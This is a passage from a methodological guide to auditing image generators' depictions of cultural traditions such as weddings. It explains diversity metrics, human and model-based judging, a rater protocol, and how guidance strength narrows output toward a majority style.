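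This is consistent with the earlier results. Holtermann's team tested older models, many of them built mainly for English, and looked at the overall appearance of people. A newer system could keep the same relationship between host and guest in every language and still change their clothes. Lyu and colleagues varied the language and the named country separately, and their results give auditors a reason to do the same. If a prompt changes both at once, an auditor can't tell which one altered the wedding.

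Some recent models also fail at the more basic task of following the prompt. In preliminary tests, Lyu and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, followed Hindi and Thai prompts less reliably than English and Chinese ones. When asked for a married couple spending their leisure time, HiDream-O1 drew a couple if the prompt was in English or Chinese, but not if it was in Hindi or Thai. The researchers therefore used Hindi and Thai prompts only with the three commercial systems. Such a model might draw no wedding at all when asked for one in Hindi, and the auditor should record that as a language failure before drawing conclusions about Indian traditions.

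Couples from two cultures need their own prompts, because a system that draws each tradition correctly may still fail to combine them. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) tests images that place people and landmarks from different cultures in one scene, and reports that results vary substantially with the language, the people and the combination of cultures. For a Bengali bride and a Japanese groom, the auditor could name both ceremonies in the prompt and check whether each person keeps the right clothes and role, or whether the whole picture follows one tradition.

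## Measuring variety among the pictures

The 200 pictures of "a wedding" in the invented audit fell into four types, and 92 per cent showed white-gown ceremonies. To compare two systems, or one system before and after an update, an auditor needs a single number for the variety in such results. Several measures exist, but they can give conflicting results for the same pictures because each counts different features as variety.

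### The effective number of traditions

The simplest measure is the number of types that appear, which is four. But this count gives the two pictures in the "other" row as much weight as the 184 white-gown ones. The effective number, which ecologists use for the mix of species in a habitat, accounts for each type's share of the pictures.

It starts from Shannon entropy, where *p* is the share of each type and ln is the natural logarithm:

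*H* = sum of *p* · ln(1/*p*) over all types

The term ln(1/*p*) measures the surprise of drawing a picture of a given type. It is zero for a type that makes up the whole batch and grows as a type becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprise across the pictures in the batch. If *k* types are equally common, each has a share of 1/*k*, so the entropy is ln *k* and its exponential is *k*. For uneven shares, exp(*H*) is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

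| | Share *p* | *p* · ln(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| White-gown ceremony | 0.92 | 0.077 |
| South Asian ceremony | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| East Asian ceremony | 0.02 | 0.078 |
| Other | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.351 |

The exponential of 0.351 is about 1.42, so the 200 pictures are as varied as a batch with 1.42 equally common types. To compare lists of different lengths, an auditor can rescale the result so that 0 means all the pictures are of one type and 1 means every type on the list is equally common. Here that gives (1.42 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.14.

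The effective number is uncertain because the counts are. The interval for the true white-gown share is 87 to 95 per cent. Across that range, the effective number is between about 1.3 and 1.7 if the other types keep their proportions relative to one another.

Like the gap from a reference distribution, the variety score depends on how the auditor divides the list. Splitting the white-gown pictures equally into church, garden and beach weddings raises the score from 1.42 to 3.90. The score also doesn't show which tradition is dominant. A system that drew Shinto weddings 92 per cent of the time, and split the rest in the same proportions, would also score 1.42, so the auditor should report the shares alongside the score.

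The effective number belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare types. For these pictures, the order-0 number is the plain count of types, 4. The order-1 number is the exponential of entropy, 1.42, and the order-2 number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, 1.18. An auditor who cares most about small communities should report the plain count too, because a tradition that appears once in 200 pictures barely changes the higher-order numbers.

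### The Vendi score

Sorting pictures by tradition takes people and time. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed a version of the effective number that needs no labels, only a measure of how similar any two pictures are. In practice, that measure usually comes from embeddings.

The calculation fills a table with the similarity of every pair of pictures, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical, and divides each entry by the number of pictures, *n*. From this table a computer extracts *n* numbers called eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and take the place of the shares:

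Vendi score = exp(sum of *λ* · ln(1/*λ*) over all eigenvalues *λ*)

With two pictures of similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2.

| Similarity of the two pictures | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.00 |

If every similarity is either 0 or 1, so that pictures are either completely different or identical, the eigenvalues are the shares of the groups, and the 200 wedding pictures would again score 1.42. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this link to the other Hill numbers, so an auditor can choose how much weight to give rare pictures here too.

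A simpler and more common measure is the average difference between pairs of pictures, but it can miss repetition. Friedman and Dieng found this with programs that generate molecules. One program produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. It ranked last for variety by the Vendi score but among the most varied by average difference, because molecules from different clusters had little in common.

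*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 such measures on simulated data and sentences from Wikipedia, but not on images. It separately varied how many categories a collection contained, how evenly the collection was spread among them, and how different the categories were. The Vendi score was among the better measures and did better than the average difference on all three properties, but no measure responded to only one of them. A rise in the Vendi score for wedding pictures could therefore mean more traditions, a more even mix, or greater differences between the same few traditions.

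### When the score rises and the tradition stays the same

A Vendi score reflects whatever its similarity measure notices, and for weddings that may be the wrong thing. Here are two invented batches of four pictures:

- **Batch A** shows four white-gown weddings, on a beach, in a church, in a garden and in a barn. Each pair of pictures has a similarity of 0.6.
- **Batch B** shows two white-gown weddings and two Hindu weddings, all in the same hotel ballroom with the same lighting. The similarity is 0.95 within each tradition and 0.8 between them.

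Batch A scores 2.56 and Batch B scores 1.54, so the batch with one tradition appears more varied than the batch with two.

The choice of similarity measure has a large effect on results for real pictures too. When Friedman and Dieng compared images pixel by pixel, the main differences were in lightness and colour. When they used embeddings from an image classifier, the main differences among cat pictures corresponded to breeds. Su and colleagues found that embeddings designed to capture writing style could not detect variety of topic. Before relying on a score, an auditor can test the embeddings on real photographs by checking whether two Yoruba weddings in different places are rated more alike than a Yoruba and an Igbo wedding in similar halls.

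Mistakes can also raise the score. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu and colleagues report a score of 2.52 for generated pictures of Moroccan kitchens and 1.67 for American ones. The Moroccan score was higher partly because some of the pictures were set outdoors or contained no kitchen. A generator that produced a different wrong ceremony each time it was prompted for "a Khasi wedding" would also score well. Friedman and Dieng point out that even random noise can get a high score, and recommend using a quality measure as well. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds a quality rating for each item into the score. For named traditions, it is clearer to discard the pictures that fail the fidelity test, then measure the variety of the rest and report how many remain.

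### Comparing generated pictures with real ones

The effective number and the Vendi score describe a batch of pictures on its own. Precision and recall compare it with a set of real photographs. Precision measures realism, and recall measures how much of the photographs' range the generator reproduces. (Researchers often call this second quality coverage, but it involves no list of traditions.)

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, introduced a widely used version. A program converts all the pictures to embeddings and draws a sphere around each one, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. Then:

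Precision = share of generated pictures that fall inside the sphere of at least one real photograph

Recall = share of real photographs that fall inside the sphere of at least one generated picture

Precision and recall can differ widely. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues restricted a face generator to its safest output, the faces were of high quality but very similar in pose, colour and background, so precision was high and recall was low. A wedding generator that kept drawing one convincing studio portrait would get the same result. Its pictures would resemble real portraits, but they would lie so close together that their spheres contained few real photographs.

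*Rarity Score* (2022) describes how a single odd picture can inflate recall, because a picture far from all the others gets a very large sphere. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes drawing spheres only around the real photographs and counting how many contain a generated picture. Neither measure corrects for a lopsided set of real photographs. If 90 per cent of them show white gowns, a generator that produces only white gowns could reach a recall of 90 per cent.

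A score for the whole picture can also hide which part of it lacks variety. Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models*, separated objects such as cars and bags from their backgrounds and scored each part. They tested an early Stable Diffusion model with prompts that named a region. The model reproduced twice as much of the real range of backgrounds for Southeast Asia as for Africa. For objects, the best region did only 1.2 times as well as the worst. The backgrounds for Africa rarely included paved streets or buildings. Scoring the parts separately could also show whether a model varies only the scenery in wedding pictures while the couple stays the same. But the background of a wedding may include the sacred fire or the shrine, so an auditor would have to decide which objects belong to the ceremony.

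### How much variety one generator lost

Basu and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early model trained on the English LAION captions they had already analysed. For each of their 20 common things, including wedding dresses, they generated 250 pictures per country with prompts such as "photo of a car in India". They compared these pictures with real ones from the training data.

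The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones, measured by the Vendi score. Precision was moderate to high and recall was close to zero, which means the generated pictures were fairly realistic but repeated a small part of what the training data contained. For example, the generated pictures of Indian cars tended to show old, battered ones, while the real pictures showed many kinds.

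This is some of the most direct evidence that a generator can reduce the variety in its data as well as reproduce its patterns, but the generated and real pictures were not fully comparable. The prompts gave only an object and a country, whereas real captions often say more. The researchers tried to limit this difference by using only pictures with short captions, but they accept that it may still explain part of the gap. The generated pictures were also often close-ups, while people photograph things in many different surroundings, so some of the lost variety may be in the backgrounds. The figure of 2.7 is an average over 20 things, and the loss for wedding dresses could be larger or smaller.

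### Asking questions about each picture

A Vendi score of 2.5 does not explain what varies. Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, developed a method that does, by asking specific questions about every picture. It has four steps:

1. Language models write questions about an object, such as "Is the roof of the house flat or sloped?", along with a list of possible answers. A separate set covers backgrounds.
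2. A vision-language model checks whether the picture shows enough to answer each question.
3. If it does, the model picks one or more answers, or "none of the above".
4. For each question, a program turns the shares of the answers into an effective number and rescales it from 0 to 1, as in the wedding example.

The vision-language model also rates each picture from 1 to 5 for the wealth it shows and for the condition of the object.

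The researchers generated 160,000 pictures, 250 for each combination of four models, ten everyday objects and 16 countries. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer questions about the pictures, and checked its answers by having three people answer 240 questions about a sample. Gemini agreed with the majority 86 per cent of the time. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's for wealth and 0.69 for condition.

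An accuracy of 86 per cent is good for single answers, but errors can make a batch look more varied than it is. Suppose every house in a batch is stone, and the model spreads its 14 per cent of errors evenly over five other materials. The batch would score about 0.18 instead of 0, so small differences between low scores mean little.

The table shows average scores for variety, with photographs from GeoDE, a collection that people in many countries contributed to, for comparison.

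| | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| GeoDE photographs | 0.60 | 0.42 |

All four models produced less varied pictures than the photographs, though the comparison isn't exact because the GeoDE sample had no pictures from India or the United States. Each newer Stable Diffusion model produced less varied pictures than the one before. Some of the oldest model's variety may come from errors, since some of its stoves were distorted, with no visible cooktop.

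FLUX.1 produced the most polished pictures. Its objects averaged 4.73 out of 5 for condition, but the variety score for condition was only 0.15, because nearly everything looked new. It drew large houses with lawns and porches in India and Nigeria as well as in Britain and the United States. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between polish and variety, but the table only partly supports that, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored lower on variety than FLUX.1 for both objects and backgrounds.

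The answers to single questions are more informative than the averages, and a developer can act on them. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, 99 per cent of Egyptian houses were made of stone. Across the four models, 77 per cent of cars in Nigeria were on dirt or gravel roads, while 85 per cent of cars in the United States were on paved roads. The Vendi score largely misses differences in background and condition. Its correlation with the new scores was 0.56 for objects, but only 0.23 for backgrounds and 0.06 for condition. Background changes may therefore affect the Vendi score less in practice than in the invented batches above, at least for pictures of single objects.

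### Adapting the method to weddings

GeoDiv's ten objects include no events, and its questions deliberately avoid local knowledge. Questions about weddings need that knowledge, so the people who helped write the list of traditions should also supply the questions. They have already said what varies between families, and those are the features in which variety matters. If the auditor asked for a Shinto bride in a white kimono, it is not a fault that every picture shows one.

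The questions should be about visible details. "Is the groom lying face down before the bride's parents?" is easier to answer consistently than "How Yoruba is this wedding?" The researchers also had the model rate how strongly a picture reflected local culture, on a scale from 1 to 5, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.41 with people's.

The table gives invented results for 100 pictures of "a Yoruba wedding", all of which passed the fidelity test.

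| Question | Answers | Variety (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Couple posing 96, groom prostrating 2, relative reading the letter 1, guests dancing 1 | 0.08 |
| Where is it? | Hall 30, garden 25, courtyard 25, street 20 | 0.99 |
| What is the main colour of the cloth? | Blue 40, burgundy 30, gold 20, green 10 | 0.87 |

The average of the three scores is 0.64, higher than the score for GeoDE's photographs of real objects, even though 96 of the 100 pictures show a couple posing. GeoDiv averages the scores for its questions within each category, but a wedding audit should report each question's score separately, starting with the question about actions.

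A score of 1 is also the wrong target for most questions, because real weddings don't divide evenly among the possible answers. The auditor can ask the same questions about photographs that Yoruba families have agreed to share, and compare how often each answer occurs in the photographs and in the generated pictures. GeoDiv's scores became stable at about 100 to 150 pictures per object and country. The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. When the researchers changed "in" to "located in", the new ranking of countries for FLUX.1 had a correlation of only 0.45 with the original.

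### Choosing a measure

| What the auditor wants to know | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many traditions appear for "a wedding", and how evenly | Effective number, from labelled pictures | Changes if the auditor divides the list differently |
| What repeats in pictures of one named tradition | Questions about each picture, as in GeoDiv | Misses anything nobody thought to ask about |
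| Whether a large, unlabelled batch contains many near-copies | Vendi score | May count new scenery as variety |
| Whether the pictures look like real photographs | Precision | Rewards one safe scene, however often it recurs |
| How much of the range of real photographs appears | Recall | Ignores traditions missing from the photographs |

Claims about traditions should be based on the labelled counts. The Vendi score is more useful for an initial sort through thousands of pictures. A very low score identifies a batch that people should look at, but a high score doesn't show whether the couple, the ceremony or only the wallpaper has changed.

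## Choosing who or what judges the pictures

An auditor needs a person or a program to decide whether each picture shows a Yoruba wedding. The auditor can ask people who practice the tradition, hire crowdworkers from anywhere, query a vision-language model, or calculate a similarity score between the picture and the prompt. Software can judge thousands of pictures in a day, but it often misses what a Yoruba guest would notice at once.

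### What raters in ten countries found missing

In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) compared human and automatic judges on pictures of social customs in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote short prompts from entries in the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on customs. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least two of three people from the country recognised the scene. That left 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates.

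Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1, Google's Imagen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Image were each given every prompt once. Safety filters blocked 295 requests, nearly all of them to Imagen 3 and mainly because the prompts involved children, leaving 3,637 pictures.

Three people from the relevant country rated each picture, for a total of 10,911 ratings. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a crowdworking site, and accepted only nationals who were born in the country and grew up mostly there. All except the Chinese raters also had to still live in their country.

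The raters gave each picture a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched its prompt. For any score below 1, they said whether the fault was in something explicit (stated in the prompt) or implicit (left out of the prompt, but expected by people from the culture). In "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", the couple is explicit, while the sacred fire and the priest are implicit.

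Raters gave less than full marks 44 per cent of the time.

| Fault | Share of ratings below 1 | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit only | 50.3% | 22% |
| Implicit only | 31.2% | 14% |
| Both | 17.9% | 8% |
| Any explicit fault | 68.2% | 30% |
| Any implicit fault | 49.1% | 22% |

The figures of 68 and 49 per cent in the paper's summary are easy to mistake for shares of all pictures. GPT-Image matched its prompts best, with an average score of 0.85, and FLUX.1 came last with 0.63.

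About two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil were about explicit faults. Raters in Japan and Iran wrote mostly about implicit ones, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothes. A program that only checks whether a picture matches the words of the prompt would therefore miss more of the faults that raters in Japan and Iran described.

Raters from the same country often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32 for how well the pictures matched the prompt. Some raters noticed the same fault but scored it differently. Two Polish raters saw that the dumplings in one picture weren't pierogi, but one scored it 0 and the other 0.5. Scores also varied with age. Chileans aged 18 to 24 gave an average of 0.77 and those aged 45 or over gave 0.45, so the make-up of a panel could decide whether a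 system passes.

### How closely automatic scores followed the raters

Nayak and colleagues also ran several automatic measures on the same pictures. The table shows how well the two best measures reproduced the raters' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model trained on human ratings of many kinds of content. VIEScore uses GPT-4o to produce a score and a reason for it.

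| | Match with the prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| One person against another | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |

These correlations are low, but two people from the same country didn't agree much more closely. VIEScore's explanations are more worrying than its scores. Four language models compared the explanations with the raters' own and rated the overlap 2.19 out of 5 on average. GPT-4o was one of the four, so it was partly grading its own work, although the researchers checked 100 of the grades by hand. Giving VIEScore the instructions written for human raters raised its correlation only from 0.30 to 0.32.

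CLIPScore, the similarity measure that gave higher scores to real elephants in Malakouti and colleagues' test of a hand game, did consistently poorly. It does better at the narrower job of picking the best of a few pictures made from the same prompt. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, tested different judges on this with 300 of the CulturalFrames prompts and three or four pictures for each. The human ratings of the chosen pictures averaged 0.73 for random choice, 0.77 for a small vision-language model, 0.80 for CLIP similarity and 0.83 for a larger vision-language model from the same family as the small one. The highest possible average was 0.93.

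The small model picked the first picture 49 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent expected by chance, and chose a different picture on 60 per cent of the prompts when the order changed. The larger model picked the first picture hardly more often than chance, but reordering still changed its choice on 43 per cent of the prompts. An auditor who asks a model to compare pictures should therefore repeat every comparison in a different order. The raters also found CLIP's choices slightly more stereotypical than random ones, though this was not true of a smaller version of CLIP.

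### What people noticed but did not score

*Back to the Communities* involved 59 people from 19 countries. Some workshop participants objected to bacon and eggs as the "standard breakfast", a default that would pass a check of whether the image matches the prompt. Participants in the same workshops also discussed canjeero, a Somali flatbread. If a generator has not learned what canjeero is, they wanted it to tell the user so instead of drawing a chapati or an Ethiopian injera.

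One woman from Switzerland found all the workshop's pictures "kind of off" and unsettling, but couldn't say why. Participants accepted that people can count objects or check historical facts, but warned that relying too heavily on such measures could bias an assessment against what a community feels.

In the last part of the study, Kiden and colleagues tested a mix of scoring and discussion on 312 pictures from Google's Gemini. Three or four people from each of eight countries (Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda) wrote down what they expected to see, rated the pictures and then talked about them.

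The discussion sometimes changed what a score meant. Irish participants gave the family pictures fairly positive emotional ratings and laughed at relatives gazing at pints of Guinness, but in conversation they described the constant drinking as small insults that added up. The Swiss group called every picture of Switzerland stereotypical but none demeaning, because the country promotes the same idealised image to tourists. Ugandans found 60 per cent of their pictures demeaning, and one feared that the grass-thatched huts would keep tourists away.

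Overall, Kiden's participants saw stereotypes in nearly 75 per cent of the pictures, while the raters in CulturalFrames flagged only 10 to 16 per cent, depending on the generator. The studies used different prompts and systems, and they also showed the pictures differently. Kiden's participants saw three pictures for each prompt, while the CulturalFrames raters saw one, which Nayak and colleagues acknowledge makes a stereotype hard to identify.

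### The case for thick evaluation

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that researchers routinely use thin measures for cultural representation, which is thick. The terms come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that one eye closed, while a thick description includes what the person meant by it. A thin evaluation of a wedding picture might note only a red dress, while a thick one would also cover what the guests would conclude from the dress.

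The researchers worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who wrote prompts about their own cultures, commented on the pictures individually and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. Their remarks fell under five headings, and the last column of the table below applies each to a Yoruba wedding.

| Heading | What participants noticed | A question for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | No prompt produced a correct picture of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower | Is the cloth really aso oke? |
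| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches | Where are the two families? |
| Specificity | Saris looked like generic northern Indian ones, not Marathi ones | Could this be an Igbo wedding? |
| Coherence | People were boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship | Is the groom prostrating himself before the right people? |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man had a beard | Does the family look poor or old-fashioned? |

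A reference photograph can settle the first question. Two Yoruba guests might disagree about the last question, and an outsider might not think to ask it.

Participants expected outsiders to mistake stereotypes for accuracy, and one Pakistani man said he would judge pictures of Africa through his own bias. People from the same country may not know each other's customs either. At the workshop in Pakistan, a participant from Skardu described ten days of Nauroz celebrations with egg-breaking contests, while another had never come across the festival in Lahore or Karachi. Ordinary crowdworkers know even less, and *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which they often lacked the expertise to make such judgments, even with reference images.

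The main drawback of thick evaluation is that its results are hard to compare. Few auditors can hold a four-hour workshop for every tradition each time a company updates its model. Two groups may also discuss different things, and the discussion changes how participants judge pictures. A Sri Lankan participant expected the group to have "a more keen eye" next time, so a later model could get a worse verdict from the same people without being any worse. Some of what participants know never becomes a criterion, because they could say only that a picture had "a vibe".

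Qadri and colleagues accept these limits on scale and generality, and think thin measures are enough where there is a definite right answer, as with a landmark. It makes sense for an audit to use discussion to find out what matters and fixed questions to compare systems.

### Turning discussion into questions

Johnson and colleagues tried this with 27 people: blind and low-vision people in the UK, and residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu in India. In hour-long workshops, participants said whether they would show each picture to the public to represent an object from their culture, such as a Kerala sari or a racing boat, and why. The researchers turned these reasons into five to ten yes-or-no conditions per object, and a picture had to meet them all.

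When a member of the team applied these conditions to the workshop pictures, their verdict matched the majority view among participants for more than 80 per cent of them. This was a generous test, because the conditions came from discussions of the same pictures. The participants were split on 33 per cent of the pictures. The team left out any condition that participants strongly disputed, and admits that this could favour the dominant view. A wedding audit can keep disputed conditions as separate questions that don't affect the pass mark.

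Using a language model in place of the workshop is risky. For example, GPT-4o's conditions for a braille notetaker, a device for blind people, included a display for visual feedback.

### A protocol for human ratings

The following procedure combines these methods for one tradition.

1. Recruit at least ten people who have taken part in such weddings, through community groups as well as crowdworking sites. Record their age, gender, region and whether they still live where the tradition is common. They should not be the people who wrote the list, so that their answers also test it.
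2. Ask them to write down what they expect to see before showing them anything, as Kiden's participants did.
3. Have five people rate each picture alone, without knowing which system drew it. If one in five holders of the tradition would object to a picture, a panel of three will include no objector 51 per cent of the time, and a panel of five 33 per cent.
4. Ask whether the picture shows the ceremony, what is missing, what is wrong or belongs to another tradition, and whether the rater would show it to the public as an example. Then show 20 pictures together and ask what keeps recurring.
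5. Mix in real photographs and some deliberately wrong ceremonies. A rater who fails half the real photographs is stricter than one who passes them all, and the auditor needs to know that before comparing traditions.
6. Hold the discussion after the ratings, and record any changed answers separately from the originals.

Auditors should include what they pay raters in their published method. Nayak's team paid $10 to $15 an hour. Johnson and colleagues paid each participant £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, about £5, in India, and cited location as the reason. Paying everyone the same rate for the same work is easier to defend. At $20 an hour and two minutes per rating, having 100 pictures rated five times each takes about 17 hours and costs about $330. Doing this for twenty traditions would cost under $7,000, not counting recruitment and discussion.

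The auditor should publish how the raters split as well as the average, and read their reasons before treating a split as noise. In Kiden's Swiss group, the only German-speaking member marked down pictures in which Bavarian lederhosen were presented as Swiss, and the French speakers didn't notice the mistake. A majority vote would have discarded the right answer because only one person knew it. The two Polish raters in CulturalFrames agreed about the dumplings and differed only in strictness, a difference that the real photographs in step 5 can help correct.

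Other disputes can't be settled by correcting a mistake. A woman living in Nigeria found a picture of a Nigerian demeaning, while two Nigerian men were satisfied with it. The auditor should report both views and who held them. A panel of people chosen for being similar would be worse, even though they would agree more often, as the women of similar ages in Kiden's Irish and Pakistani groups did.

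### Checking an automatic judge first

A vision-language model can answer the same fixed questions when an audit needs more pictures than people can rate, provided the auditor first compares its answers with people's. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o apply their conditions to 300 new pictures. Depending on the object, it agreed with a team member on 78 to 88 per cent of the pictures, but it was too lenient on five of the six objects. The human judge rejected all 50 pictures of the racing boat, while GPT-4o approved 17 per cent of them.

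GPT-4o was right about a cane's colour 98 per cent of the time, but about the shape of the boat's stern only 43 per cent. It may therefore struggle to judge pictures of weddings, where the arrangement of people often identifies the ceremony. GeoDiv's model judge was likewise better at answering concrete questions than at rating how local a picture looked.

An overall agreement rate can hide this leniency. In the invented example below, a panel of Yoruba raters and a model judged the same 100 pictures of "a Yoruba wedding".

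| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel passes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Panel fails | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The model agrees with the panel on 82 pictures. But a program that failed every picture would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which here is 0.20 × 0.34 + 0.80 × 0.66, or 0.596:

Kappa = (0.82 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.55

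The model's agreement with the panel is moderate. It passes 18 of the 20 good pictures (a sensitivity of 90 per cent) and rejects 64 of the 80 bad ones (a specificity of 80 per cent). Its overall pass rate is 34 per cent, compared with the panel's 20 per cent.

Now suppose the company updates its generator, and the model passes 41 per cent of 2,000 new pictures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction:

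Corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 30 per cent. But the specificity comes from only 80 pictures, so its 95 per cent interval is about 70 to 87 per cent. The corrected rate would be 18 per cent at the low end of that interval and 36 per cent at the high end. The 2,000 new pictures add little precision when the check used only 100, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such small samples make the correction unstable.

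The check also depends on whose ratings the auditor uses. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five Americans and five Chinese people answered evaluative questions about 626 generated pictures of food, fashion and architecture. Members of each group agreed well with one another (alphas of 0.86 and 0.74), but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. The researchers had chosen topics likely to divide the groups, so the result is weak evidence about pictures in general, but no single judge could have matched both groups on these pictures.

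The six vision-language models in the study were closer to the Chinese raters overall, partly because those raters gave the disputed pictures higher ratings. The models gave 1 or 2 out of 5 in only 6 to 16 per cent of cases. Telling them to answer as an American produced a few more low ratings, but not nearly enough to match the American raters. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. For a wedding audit, that could mean separate figures for younger and older raters, or for raters at home and abroad.

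### When the judge shares the generator's gaps

A vision-language model trained on few pictures of Khasi weddings may classify a generic ceremony as a Khasi one. The image generator may have the same gap, because both models are often trained on English-language web data. The audit is then circular, because the judge lacks the knowledge it is meant to test for. If a similar vision-language model also scored the generator's pictures during training, the generator may already be tuned to produce pictures that the auditor's model rates highly.

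A judge that misses more errors in pictures of a less familiar tradition can make the generator appear to draw that tradition best. Suppose a generator draws both Punjabi and Khasi weddings correctly 20 per cent of the time, and the judge passes 90 per cent of the correct pictures of each. If the judge also passes 20 per cent of the wrong Punjabi pictures and 50 per cent of the wrong Khasi ones, it will pass 34 per cent of all the Punjabi pictures and 58 per cent of all the Khasi ones.

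Adding more models doesn't solve the problem if they all share the same gap. Lyu and colleagues had people and three vision-language models compare pairs of pictures for how strongly they expressed a social value. The models agreed with one another 74 per cent of the time and the people only 54 per cent, but the models' majority choices matched the people's only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.15). Most of the people saw no real difference in 30 of the 60 pairs, whereas most of the models saw no difference in only five. In Seo's experiment, the small model and a weaker one agreed on 59 prompts, and their choices on those prompts were worse than random.

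A comparative design reduces the problem when the judge makes the same errors on both sides. If one judge assesses two generators on the same tradition, then:

Gap in observed rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × gap in true rates

In the Yoruba example, the observed rate rises from 34 to 41 per cent and the corrected rate from 20 to 30. The observed rates understate the improvement but get its direction right, and the auditor could have learned the direction without knowing the judge's exact error rates. The formula does not guarantee the right direction when comparing different traditions, as the Khasi example shows.

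It can also fail between generators. If the update made the wrong ceremonies more convincing, and the judge's specificity fell from 80 to 71 per cent, the observed rate would also rise to 41 per cent with no improvement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* treats this kind of shift as the key risk in using one human-rated sample for several systems.

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses another paired design, in which the same model judges items with and without cultural context, alongside controls that don't need it. An auditor could do the same by giving the judge a Khasi family's description of the ceremony in half the runs. If the verdicts change, the description supplied something the judge lacked. If they don't, the judge may not have needed the description or may not have used it, and only Khasi raters can tell the auditor which.

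## Finding where the narrowing happens

After people have sorted the pictures, an auditor knows how narrow the output is but not which stage narrowed it. If a generator draws white gowns more often than they appear in its training pictures, any of guidance, preference tuning, the last stage of training or prompt revision could be responsible. A developer who fixes the wrong stage will see little change.

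### How guidance enlarges a majority

Guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt while the model is drawing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the distribution it aims for. At strength *w*, the chance of drawing picture *x* for prompt *y* is proportional to:

*p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*)ʷ

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of drawing the picture with an empty prompt, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the chance that such a picture would have the caption *y*. For a whole style of wedding, the formula becomes:

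Guided share is proportional to *b* · (*p*/*b*)ʷ

A style's share of the pictures for "a wedding" at strength 1 is *p*, and its share of the wedding pictures the model draws with an empty prompt is *b*. If *b* is the same for every style, it cancels out, and guidance at strength *w* raises each share to the power *w*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At strength 2, shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, so the largest style's share rises to 0.49/0.54, or 91 per cent.

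| Strength | White gown | Hindu | Yoruba | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 2.23 |
| 2 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 1.43 |
| 3 | 97% | 2% | 0.3% | 1.14 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.04% | 1.04 |

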